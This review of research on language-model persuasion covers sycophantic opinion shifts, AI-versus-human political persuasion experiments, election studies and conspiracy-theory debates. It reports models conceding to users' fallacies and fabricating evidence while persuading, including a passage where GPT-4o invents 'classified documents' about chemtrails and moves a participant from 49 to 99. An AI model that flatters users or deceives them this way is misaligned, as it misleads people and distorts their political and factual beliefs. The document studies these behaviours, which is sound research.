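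How often a model notices fallacies also depends heavily on the character it plays. GPT-4 Turbo noticed 59.6 percent of fallacies when Niu and colleagues gave its character a critical personality and 8.9 percent when the character was submissive. A submissive character should perhaps miss fallacies, so the model may have scored low because it played the role well. The difference still suggests that models often don't use their ability to notice fallacies, and chatbots trained to be agreeable may be less likely to use it. All of these models are old, and it is unclear how far results from Chinese conversations apply in other languages.

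### Shifting a model's political opinions

Researchers can also measure how easily a model's stated opinion changes on contested questions, where there is no correct answer to defend. In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) asked five models 30 disputed political, historical and religious questions, both alone and with three to seven one-sentence arguments for one side. Llama 3.3 70B answered "yes" to 3 of the 30 questions without arguments and to 13 with them. Most answers across the five models did not change, and the arguments never made a model less favourable to the side they supported.

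*Echoes of Agreement* (Kaur, 2025) tested whether arguments for or against a statement changed how much models agreed with it. It used 62 statements from the Political Compass, an online test of political views, and scored answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Mistral's average was −0.28 with no argument, 0.79 after an argument in favour and −0.58 after one against. But arguments in favour did not raise DeepSeek-R1's average, and Llama 3.2 agreed slightly more with statements after arguments against them when the argument and the question were in the same prompt.

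The two researchers explain their results differently. Kaur attributes the shifts to sycophancy. Cisneros-Velarde rejects that explanation because the effect weakened when the arguments belonged to a different question. If the model simply agreed with anything in its prompt, the effect should have been equally strong with either set of arguments.

However, this control does not rule out sycophancy. A model cannot infer the user's view on this topic from arguments about another, so a sycophantic model would have less information about which answer would please the user. Layout also had an effect that the content of the arguments cannot explain. gpt-oss-120b's "yes" answers rose from 4 to 18 when the arguments were in one paragraph, but only to 5 when the prompt presented the same arguments as statements the model had already accepted.

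A better test would vary only who holds the arguments, for example by attributing them to the user in one version and to the user's opponent in another. Related evidence suggests such cues matter. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) finds that how a user phrases a belief affects whether models go along with it, and that larger models go along less.

Changing an opinion in response to an argument can be reasonable, and people do it too. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2026), arguments written by language models raised and lowered plausibility ratings by humans and by other models in similar ways. These shifts are suspicious because a single familiar sentence about a famous controversy is unlikely to contain anything that was not already in a large model's training data many times over.

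### Why giving way matters in a long conversation

Suppose a user tells a model that the trial in the East proves Velmark's teenagers vote more than young adults. The model replies that the trial in the West had the opposite result. The user insists twice that the West was a special case, without saying why, and the model concedes. Three turns later the user asks for a short article, and the model writes that "the regional trials showed" higher turnout among teenagers.

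The user's hasty generalization now appears as the model's own claim. Readers of the article cannot tell that it came from the user, and the user may take it as independent confirmation. The model may also build on it in later turns. In a debate with a persuasive user, a model that began with an accurate answer could end up restating the user's mistakes in more polished form.

No one appears to have measured how often a model that accepts an error in a political conversation repeats it later. LoFa ends a trial as soon as the model gives the wrong answer, and the conversations in the opinion studies last one or two turns. Researchers could continue such trials after the model accepts the error, change the subject, and later ask for a text in which the error might reappear.

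### Do models understand the arguments they make?

de Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, argue that a model can debate convincingly without understanding the debate. They collected 51 debates, of which 38 were between a person and a model and 13 between two models. In most of them, the models followed a set of debating rules that covered when to challenge a claim, ask a question or concede. Participants rated the models that followed these rules 3.8 out of 5 for persuasiveness.

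Five professional annotators then answered questions about each argument, such as whether it gave reasons, whether the reasons were relevant and consistent, and whether it dealt with earlier objections. They also scored each argument and named a winner for each debate. Four other models answered the same questions.

The annotators agreed closely with each other about the arguments, with an average kappa of 0.86, but no model's average kappa with them was above about 0.3. The models often found no reasons where the annotators saw some, and they rarely called a debate a draw, although the annotators did so 24 percent of the time. On average, the models declared the side they had given more points the winner in only 55 percent of their decisions, compared with 73 percent for the annotators.

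De Wynter and Yuan conclude from this that successful argument does not require understanding. The evidence that the models argued successfully is modest. Annotators named the first player, usually the human, as the winner in 39 percent of debates and the second player in 37 percent. Among people who debated a model with the special rules, 11 percent said they had changed their minds.

Another limitation is that the models that debated (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and ChatGPT) were not the ones that answered the questions (GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1). The researchers separated them so that no model would favour its own arguments, which is sensible for a test of judging. But as a result, the study did not show that any single model both debated well and failed to understand.

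Some of the questions were also hard for people. The annotators' agreement with each other on who had won was only 0.41, while GPT-4o's agreement with their majority verdict was 0.49, so on this question the model did no worse than a person might. The mismatch between points and winners may not be a mistake either, because a debater can lose on total points and still win with one decisive argument.

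A more basic reply is that labelling an argument is a different skill from making one. Many people can answer an objection well without being able to say which of their sentences was a premise. A model that replies relevantly to a challenge must in some sense have registered what the challenge was about. de Wynter and Yuan could answer that a model may produce a suitable reply from familiar patterns without grasping why it is suitable. Their experiment does not decide between these views, because a model could label arguments poorly on either one.

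Other work supports a middle position. *GroundWork* (2026) cites research in which models identified claims, premises and how these supported or attacked each other, and even reconstructed unstated assumptions. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) asked models to rank the arguments in a debate without telling them which ones supported or attacked which. The models partly succeeded, but their rankings depended heavily on the length of the debate and the order of the arguments.

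Sensitivity to order is a practical problem for anyone who wants a model to check its own reasoning, because an argument keeps the same structure when its text is rearranged. To test de Wynter and Yuan's claim directly, researchers would have to let a current model debate, question it about the arguments it had just made, and ask human debaters the same questions about their own arguments.

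## Experiments on persuading people about policies and candidates

Several large experiments have measured political persuasion by recording people's opinions before and after a conversation with a model that argued for an assigned side. Whether an argument makes a model give up its own answer reveals little about how a voter would react to it. The researchers rated the accuracy of the models' claims but not the soundness of their reasoning, so these experiments provide more evidence about false facts than about fallacies.

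### Nineteen models and eight strategies

Hackenburg and colleagues published the largest of these experiments in *Science* in December 2025. According to the published paper, 42,357 people took part, all of them adults in the UK. The preprint reports 76,977 participants, but that is the number of responses, and some people took part more than once.

Each person rated their agreement with a political stance from 0 to 100, exchanged between two and ten turns with a model, and then rated the stance again. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A control group chatted with a model about something nonpolitical, such as pets or phones. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards, in percentage points. If the control group averages 50 and the other group 59, the effect is 9 points, whether many people changed their ratings slightly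 or a few changed them a lot.

Hackenburg and colleagues call the experiment's set of 707 stances politically balanced, although they classed 49 percent as Labour positions and 31 percent as Conservative.

In each conversation, the model received one of eight instructions at random.

| Strategy | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information | Present many high-quality facts and much evidence |
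| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views before arguing |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a narrative |
| Norms | Show that other people agree with the stance |
| Moral reframing | Connect the stance to the person's core values |
| Debate | Use rhetorical techniques from debates in the UK Parliament |
| Mega | Choose freely among all of the above |
| None | Be as persuasive as possible |

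The information strategy worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be persuasive. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, which earlier studies had tested in conversations between people, did worse than the plain instruction. A model has no personal experiences, so it can follow the storytelling instruction literally only by inventing some. Accuracy scores probably miss these inventions, because a fact-checker cannot look up a claim such as "my neighbour lost her job".

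### What made models more persuasive

A single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points more. About 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

A model's size mattered less than its post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that using ten times as much computing power in pretraining makes a model 1.6 points more persuasive. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two are thought to be about the same size. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added only 0.4 points, despite widespread fears about personalized messages.

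The researchers also built a reward model by training a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The procedure didn't check whether replies were true. It raised the average effect of two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B, by 2.3 points from a baseline of 7.3, while commercial models gained an average of 0.6 points. According to the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B went from about 6 points to about 9, which put it level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop, so a persuasive system doesn't require access to a leading company's technology.

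Information density, or the number of fact-checkable claims, accounts for part of these differences. When told to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, but the 95 percent interval was very wide, from 0.09 to 0.99.

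The number of claims cannot fully explain how persuasive a model is. The reward model increased the open models' output by 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would account for a gain of about 0.35 points, but Hackenburg and colleagues observed 2.3. They estimate that information density explains 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across all their conditions, and 75 percent among models post-trained by companies. They randomly assigned strategies but not the number of claims, and an instruction to use evidence may also change a model's tone or choice of arguments.

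A later experiment suggests that the information prompt doesn't make every model more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave the same prompt to models that argued with Americans about immigration and the minimum wage, then measured the share of people who took the model's side. GPT-4.1 raised this share by 12.7 percentage points with the information prompt and by 17.1 with a plain instruction to persuade. Across both of their experiments, Chen and colleagues conclude that the information prompt made Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT models substantially less so. Anyone who wants to persuade people with a new model would have to test the prompt on that model first.

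### The cost in accuracy

Overall, 81 percent of the claims in the *Science* experiment counted as accurate, meaning they scored above 50 out of 100. The share fell sharply when the most persuasive models used the most persuasive strategy.

| Model | Accurate claims, other strategies | Accurate claims, information strategy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
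| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

The instruction asked for high-quality facts, so these models became less accurate without anyone telling them to mislead. Some of the drop may come from the automated checker, which could wrongly reject true but obscure facts. GPT-4.5's figures also differ by 12 to 16 points between two experiments on the same issues, so none of these percentages is fixed for a given model.

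A person who talked to the information-driven version of GPT-4o heard roughly twice as many true statements as a person who talked to a version using another strategy, even though a smaller percentage of its claims were accurate. That person also heard more than four times as many false or doubtful statements. For the information-driven version, 62 percent of 25 claims is 15.5 accurate claims and 9.5 inaccurate ones. Under the other strategies, 78 percent of 10 claims would be 7.8 accurate and 2.2 inaccurate.

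Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated the effect of combining every technique that increases persuasion. They used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, and measured how much those conversations had actually changed people's views.

| | Average conversation | Most persuasive setup |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Fact-checkable claims | 5.6 | 22.5 |
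| Share inaccurate | 16.0% | 30.0% |
| Inaccurate claims | 0.9 | 6.75 |
| Accurate claims | 4.7 | 15.75 |

The last two rows are approximate because they multiply the averages above them. The preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues gives slightly lower figures of 22.1 claims, with 29.7 percent inaccurate, or about 6.6 inaccurate claims. With either set of figures, the most persuasive setup produced more than seven times as many inaccurate claims as the average conversation. That setup moved opinions by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed with the stance at first.

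Other results from the same experiments are evidence against a general rule that making models more persuasive makes them less accurate. Among open models that received identical post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 points and left their persuasiveness about the same. Using a reward model to select replies purely for their effect on people lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points. The experiments with simulated customers and voters might suggest a much larger loss, but picking the best of 12 replies optimizes for persuasion less strongly than training a model on that reward would.

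Accuracy fell most when the number of claims rose sharply. A model that has to produce 25 facts about school funding in nine minutes may run out of facts it can state accurately. This explanation fits the account of fabrication as guesswork, but nobody has shown that it is the cause.

### Whether the false claims do the persuading

The most persuasive conversations might contain more falsehoods because falsehoods persuade, or because a model that makes many claims gets more of them wrong. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information in 1,840 conversations, and compared them with conversations that used the ordinary information prompt. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points. Persuasion fell by 0.7 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

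Calculated from the published figures, the 95 percent interval for that difference runs from about −1.7 to +0.3, so the instruction to fabricate helped the persuader little or not at all. But the instruction barely changed what the model wrote. It raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points, which is half a claim in a conversation with 20, and no experiment of this size could detect the effect of half a claim. The result is therefore better evidence about the effect of the instruction than about the effect of false claims.

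In a second test, the researchers compared all the conditions in the study and found that those with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive once they accounted for the total number of claims. David Rand, who worked on both this study and the election experiments, summarized the finding in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* by saying that lies are not more compelling than truth.

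False claims could still be as compelling as true ones. If a listener gives both the same weight, false claims have no special power, but each one still moves opinion. The 6.75 inaccurate claims in the most persuasive setup would then have contributed to its effect, and a model that had to delete them without finding replacements would persuade less. Hackenburg and colleagues cautiously call falsehoods a by-product of persuasion, which fits both readings. A decisive experiment would keep the number of claims fixed and vary only how many are true.

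### Three elections

Opinions about candidates are harder to change than opinions about policies that people rarely think about. In a *Nature* paper, Lin and colleagues had language models argue for candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They also ran a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics.

More than 2,000 Americans placed themselves on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump). Each then talked to a model that argued for one of the two candidates, focusing on either policy or personality. The candidates were Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre in Canada, and Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki in Poland. People knew in advance that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and the models had instructions to stay truthful.

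The table shows how much more likely people were to say they would vote for a candidate if they had talked to that candidate's advocate rather than the rival's.

| Election | Candidate | Increase (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada | Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
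| Poland | Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland | Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

Each figure is the difference between a group pushed towards a candidate and a group pushed away from that candidate, so it overstates what one advocate can do alone. Lin and colleagues also compared people's answers before and after the conversation, and found that intentions to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points and intentions to vote for Trump by 1.4. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger, perhaps because voters there had weaker feelings about the candidates, while almost all Americans already had an opinion of Trump by late 2024.

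The US conversations also made people say they were more likely to vote, but only when the model favored the candidate they already supported. Trump supporters rated themselves 2.6 points more likely to vote after talking to the pro-Trump model, and Harris supporters rated themselves 2.4 points more likely after talking to the pro-Harris model. Neither model discouraged the other candidate's supporters from voting. Most people had already put their chance of voting at 100 percent, which left little room for an increase. About a third of the US effect on candidate preference remained more than a month later, similar to the persistence in the *Science* study.

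In Canada and Poland, some models were instructed to avoid facts and evidence. Intentions to vote for Poilievre rose by 7.2 points when the model advocating for him could use facts, but by only 2.5 points when it could not. The ban made no significant difference to vote choice for the other three candidates in the two countries. Facts seem to help, in line with the *Science* study, but the evidence on votes is less consistent than the Poilievre result alone suggests.

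### Why arguments for right-wing candidates were less accurate

In all three countries, models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for the candidate on the right. The fact-checker may have been biased, as the earlier discussion of fact-checking explains. If the gap is real, it could have several causes.

One possible explanation is the text that models learn from. Nature Asia quotes a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, which attributes uneven inaccuracy to imbalances in what models "know". More of the favourable material about right-wing candidates could be false, and a model asked for favourable material could repeat it. A lack of training text about these candidates cannot be the whole explanation, since few people have had more coverage than Trump.

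The candidates may also matter. A model that faithfully advocates for a candidate uses the campaign's arguments, so if one campaign makes more false statements, its advocate will probably do so too, even if the model could have argued for the same policies accurately. Post-training could also make models better at defending positions that their developers or raters favor, leaving them with weaker evidence for the other side.

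Three elections are also too few to separate ideology from the other things the candidates had in common. Trump, Poilievre and Nawrocki each ran against a candidate from the party that led the national government. Challengers tend to argue that things have got worse, which requires claims about prices, crime or migration, while a government's candidate can list things it has done. If attacks on a government's record are easier to get wrong, the gap would reverse in an election with a left-wing challenger. Researchers could repeat the experiment in such an election to check this, and could also have models argue for the same policy with and without a candidate's name.

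The less accurate advocates, those arguing for the candidate on the right, had no consistent advantage. That candidate gained less than the opponent in the United States and Poland and more in Canada, and the two candidates' intervals overlap in each country. This is weak evidence against the idea that false claims win votes, because the candidates differed in many other ways.

### What the referees asked for

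*Nature* published the referees' reports on an earlier manuscript, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, which covered only the presidential election and the Massachusetts measure. The first referee doubted that the results applied to language models in general and asked for a comparison of several models. The referee also objected that the evidence on strategies was correlational. Successful conversations contained more facts, but this does not establish that the facts caused the success. The referee therefore wanted Lin's team to assign strategies at random, and to add or remove misinformation to see whether it changed the effect.

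The final paper addresses much of this. It adds experiments in Canada and Poland, with strategies assigned at random, and compares accuracy across models. It also corrects for the number of statistical tests, as the referee had requested. But its conditions varied whether models could use facts, tailor their arguments or be specific, not whether the facts were true. The fabrication arm of the *Science* study comes closest to the experiment the referee proposed, but it changed accuracy too little to settle the question.

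The second referee recommended publication but wanted examples of accurate and inaccurate content. The referee asked whether a model's statement that Trump managed the pandemic effectively is a factual claim or a subjective judgement. The supplement to the final paper now includes sample statements with their ratings. The referee also found the warnings about democracy too gloomy, because the models had been polite and fairly accurate, and the cable news and social media they might displace also have faults.

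The third referee worried that a shift from 100 to 98 on the preference scale means little, and asked how many people had crossed the midpoint. The published analysis of vote choice partly addresses this concern, because changing a vote is a bigger shift than holding the same preference less strongly. The referee also asked who had dropped out of the conversations. People who stay to the end may be more open to a chatbot's arguments, and voters in a real campaign would not be paid to stay.

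### Models against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) had models compete directly with people, which neither of the December 2025 papers did. The study included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants, who were not told whether their partner was human. It tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the experiments on political attitudes, the researchers gave all six the information strategy. The debaters chose the ten British policy stances that they expected to argue best.

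| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week ahead | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
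| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The tournament winners, canvassers and debaters competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which increased with their effect on people. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. In comparisons within the same experiment, the models' lead over people was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after. The debaters' improvement of 1.0 point was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual persuader's estimated effect exceeded the models' average.

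The models wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. In one condition, the researchers limited the models to about 55 words per message and made them wait 92 seconds before replying. The models' lead over the coached debaters then fell to 0.0 points (95 percent interval −1.7 to +1.6).

Hackenburg and colleagues again attribute the advantage to information density. The unrestricted models made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted ones made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect.

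The tie itself fits this explanation less well. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies a rise from roughly 3 to 4.6. The restricted models made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but were no more persuasive. Each of the debaters' claims therefore seems to have been more persuasive, perhaps because a good debater answers the objection a person has just raised. Slowing the models down may also have made them less persuasive in other ways, for instance by making people impatient.

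The researchers used automated checks to measure the accuracy of every persuader's messages. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. The number of accurate claims explained 75 percent of the variation in persuasion, compared with 89 percent for the number of all claims. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. These are correlations, but they suggest that false claims persuade about as well as true ones. Listeners also seemed to rarely notice the difference, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

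The last experiment compared Claude Opus 4.6 with canvassers from a fundraising firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. People could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude by about 21 pence, relative to a conversation on a neutral topic. So Claude's advantage extends beyond stated opinions to a small act, although giving away part of an unexpected pound is very different from changing a vote.

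By September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the shift in opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 for the models and from 7.3 to 0.4 for the human persuaders. The models' remaining lead of 1.5 points was statistically significant. The difference in donations had disappeared after four and a half months.

### Earlier findings of parity

A 2025 meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, found that language models and humans were about equally persuasive. The 2026 paper cites a 2023 meta-analysis with a similar result for earlier AI systems. Those averages and the new experiments can both be right because the models, format and human opponents have changed.

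Newer models account for part of the difference. Chen and colleagues report that an earlier experiment, which used Claude 3.5, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. In August 2025 they tested four newer models in a similar setting. Conversations with these models raised support for letting immigrants without legal status pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. No model refused to argue the side it was given. But the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical conversation took seven turns and included more than 600 words from the model. A person with as much time to talk might have done better than the video.

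The format of an experiment also affects the pooled averages. A single message from GPT-4o was about a third less persuasive than a conversation with it, so a comparison based on short written messages leaves out much of what a model gains by replying to people. Limits on length also reduce a model's advantage, since in the 2026 experiments the best-prepared debaters matched the models only when the models had to write as briefly and slowly as people do.

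Even when restricted to the length of human messages, the models moved opinions by almost 10 points, about twice as much as ordinary people did. An average of earlier studies is therefore a poor guide to how a current model will compare with an untrained volunteer, even if both write short messages.

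## Experiments on arguing for and against conspiracy theories

When a model argues about most conspiracy theories, which blame events on secret plots by powerful people, researchers can check both its facts and its conclusion. For example, the conclusion that the Moon landings were faked is false. When a model argues about a tax or a candidate, researchers can check only its facts. Costello and colleagues used conspiracy theories to test whether a model can persuade people of the truth more easily than of a falsehood. The July 2026 version of their paper covers four experiments with 3,996 American adults.

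### One theory, two sides

Each participant described a conspiracy theory that they felt unsure about and gave reasons for and against believing it. A language model screened out firm believers, firm sceptics and people who answered carelessly. Participants then read a one-sentence summary of their theory and rated their confidence that it was true, from 0 to 100. Only those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 continued.

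Half of the participants, chosen at random, talked to a model that argued for the theory, and the other half talked to a model that argued against it. They could send up to ten messages, though most sent four or five. They then rated the same sentence again.

Both groups started near the middle of the scale, so belief had about as much room to rise as to fall. If people can tell strong arguments from weak ones, or if true conclusions have better evidence, the model should lower belief more when arguing against a conspiracy theory than it raises belief when arguing for one.

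| Model | Instruction on evidence | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with most of its safety training removed | May invent evidence | 1,092 |
| Standard GPT-4o | May invent evidence | 814 |
| Standard GPT-4o | Must use accurate and truthful arguments | 818 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Grok 4 | May invent evidence | 1,272 |

The models were allowed to invent evidence whether they argued for or against a conspiracy theory, so three of the experiments compare true conclusions with false ones, not honest methods with dishonest ones. None had a control group that heard no persuasion, so part of the change in either group could have come from thinking about the theory for longer. That would not explain the difference between the two groups, since it applies to both.

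### No advantage for the truth

With standard GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points among people who heard the case for their theory and fell by 12.9 points among people who heard the case against it. The sizes of these changes did not differ significantly. Of the model's claims in support of the theories, 22.8 percent were false. The version without safety training produced similar changes, a rise of 13.7 points and a fall of 12.1, so OpenAI's safeguards did little to stop GPT-4o from promoting conspiracy theories. The consent form had warned all participants that the information might be inaccurate.

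In the experiment with the modified GPT-4o, 16 percent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 8 percent of those who heard the case for it. The averages don't show this difference. Arguing for a theory tended to make many people slightly more sympathetic to it, while arguing against it led a smaller number to give it up almost entirely. This may give the truth a kind of advantage, but the researchers noticed the pattern only after seeing the data.

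An earlier version of the paper breaks down the same experiment's results by topic. Among people who discussed whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job, belief rose by 19 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 26 when it argued against it. The corresponding changes were 21 and 18 points for theories about COVID-19, and 14 and 6 points for theories about manipulated US elections. The 95 percent interval for the 6-point fall included zero, and only 56 people discussed elections, too few to show that political theories are harder to debunk.

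### From 49 to 99 to 10

One participant in that experiment was unsure whether the government spreads "chemtrails", supposed chemicals in the trails behind aircraft, to control people's behaviour, and gave a first rating of 49. The model endorsed the theory at once, describing secret spraying programmes, "classified documents" and laboratory tests that had found barium, aluminium and strontium in the air. Its later messages described illness and damage to ecosystems, argued that exposing people without their consent was wrong, and expressed sympathy with the participant's anger.

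The participant first replied that the spraying "looks like it affects more than behavior", later called it "scary", and finally wrote that "everyone needs to stand up and help with change". The participant's second rating was 99, and it fell to 10 after a corrective conversation.

A fact-checker could have looked for the documents and the laboratory tests. The argument also had a logical gap that no fact-check would reveal. Even if the air contained these metals, that would not show that anyone had sprayed them, let alone to control behaviour. The participant noticed that the model had moved on from behaviour but took the new topics as further support. A rise of 50 points is far above the average in this experiment, which was under 14.

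### Telling the model to be truthful

In the third experiment, the researchers withdrew permission to invent evidence and told standard GPT-4o that it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments". When it argued for the theories, 5.9 percent of its claims were false, down from 22.8 percent, and belief rose by 4.55 points, down from 11.9. Arguments against the theories worked about as well as before.

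The model had no new information and no search tool, so it must already have been able to avoid most of the false claims. Accidental guesswork, which can lead models to invent studies, therefore cannot explain all of them. The earlier version of the paper calls this deception "volitional", which is a strong word given that the model had explicit permission to make things up.

Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model was supposed to promote the theory but made no real attempt to. The earlier version, which put the rise in belief at 4.83 points, reports that this happened in about 15 percent of cases. In a sample of 60, the model had often started out arguing for the theory but ended up arguing against it as it brought in accurate facts. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average.

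The remaining 85 percent must then have raised belief by about 8 points, two thirds of the original 11.9, since 0.85 × 8.1 − 0.15 × 14.4 is roughly 4.8. The earlier version says that the truth instruction made these conversations 67 percent less effective, but by its own numbers they kept 67 percent of their effect. Slightly more than half of the overall drop came from weaker persuasion, and the rest from refusals and changes of side.

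Costello and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to paltering, or misleading people with true statements. They distinguish local truth, the accuracy of each claim, from global truth, the accuracy of the conclusion the claims support. The instruction made individual claims more accurate but did not ensure that the conclusion was true. For example, someone arguing for chemtrails could truthfully say that scientists have proposed spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, and that air samples contain aluminium. These statements could mislead a listener who doesn't know that a proposal is not a secret programme, and that ordinary dust contains aluminium because the metal is common in rock.

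Results from the quarter of conversations rated most accurate support this explanation. Belief still rose by 13.4 points with the modified GPT-4o, 9.7 with the standard version and 8.2 with the truth instruction. However, the researchers did not assign accuracy at random, and some theories have more true evidence in their favour than others. One popular topic was the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. A model can defend that idea accurately without misleading anyone, so some of the remaining effect may be ordinary persuasion.

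The comparison between experiments has other weaknesses. The researchers did not randomly assign the truth instruction within one group, and participants in the third experiment were about 11 years younger on average than those in the first two. Age is less likely to explain the drop, however, because the results for arguments against the theories stayed steady. The new instruction also both withdrew permission to invent evidence and added a rule, so it is unclear whether the rule was necessary. This matters for ordinary use because most people who ask a chatbot for an argument never tell it that it may invent evidence.

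Even so, this is better evidence on the role of false claims than the fabrication test in the *Science* study of British policy issues, where an instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Here the share of false claims changed by 17 points, and the model became substantially less persuasive when arguing for the side that had relied on them. Invented evidence probably accounted for some of the persuasion, although the instruction in this experiment may also have made the model sound less confident.

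### Four newer models

In the fourth experiment, newer models had the same permission to invent evidence, with their developers' normal safeguards in place. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to mislead people. Between 40.7 and 88.6 percent of the claims the other three models made in support of the theories were false, compared with 22.8 percent for standard GPT-4o.

The newer models also wrote around 2,580 words per conversation, about twice as much as standard GPT-4o, so participants had far more to evaluate. More capable models are evidently not more truthful when someone tells them to deceive. GPT-5.2's behaviour shows that developers can prevent much of this deception without making a model useless for debunking. Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro partway through the experiment, so the Gemini results mix two versions. All four developers have since released newer models.

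A model that refuses to promote a conspiracy theory may still argue for one side of a political issue. In Chen and colleagues' study of immigration and the minimum wage, no model refused to argue the position it was given. Developers have good reason to treat the two requests differently, because a model can argue for a higher minimum wage without deceiving anyone.

These false claims also came from models instructed to mislead, and ordinary questions can produce very different answers. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) reports that the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked chatbots about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat falsehoods uncritically, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

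### Undoing the damage

Before leaving, everyone who had heard the case for a theory read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information. They then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the whole earlier conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim in it. Belief fell by 17.7 points in the experiment with the modified GPT-4o and by 14.6 in the one with the standard version. In both, people ended up believing their theory less than they had at the start.

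Participants received the correction within minutes, after an admission that the AI had probably misled them, and it answered the exact claims they had heard. Few people who hear a false argument in everyday life get such help. The experiments also do not separate the effect of the admission from that of the second conversation. Rebutting false claims is a poor remedy for paltering, which misleads with true claims, so a corrector has to supply the facts that the first model left out.

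Costello and colleagues took all their ratings in a single session, so they don't know how long the new beliefs would have lasted without a correction. There is longer-term evidence on reducing belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo argue with 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Belief fell by about 20 percent, and the effect was still there two months later.

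*Science*, which published that study, has since issued a formal warning about it. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published analysis applied the participant screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers told the journal that their corrected results match the originals in direction, size and statistical significance, and *Science* is checking them. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The main finding therefore looks sound, though the exact figures may change.

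### Who changed their minds, and what they might post

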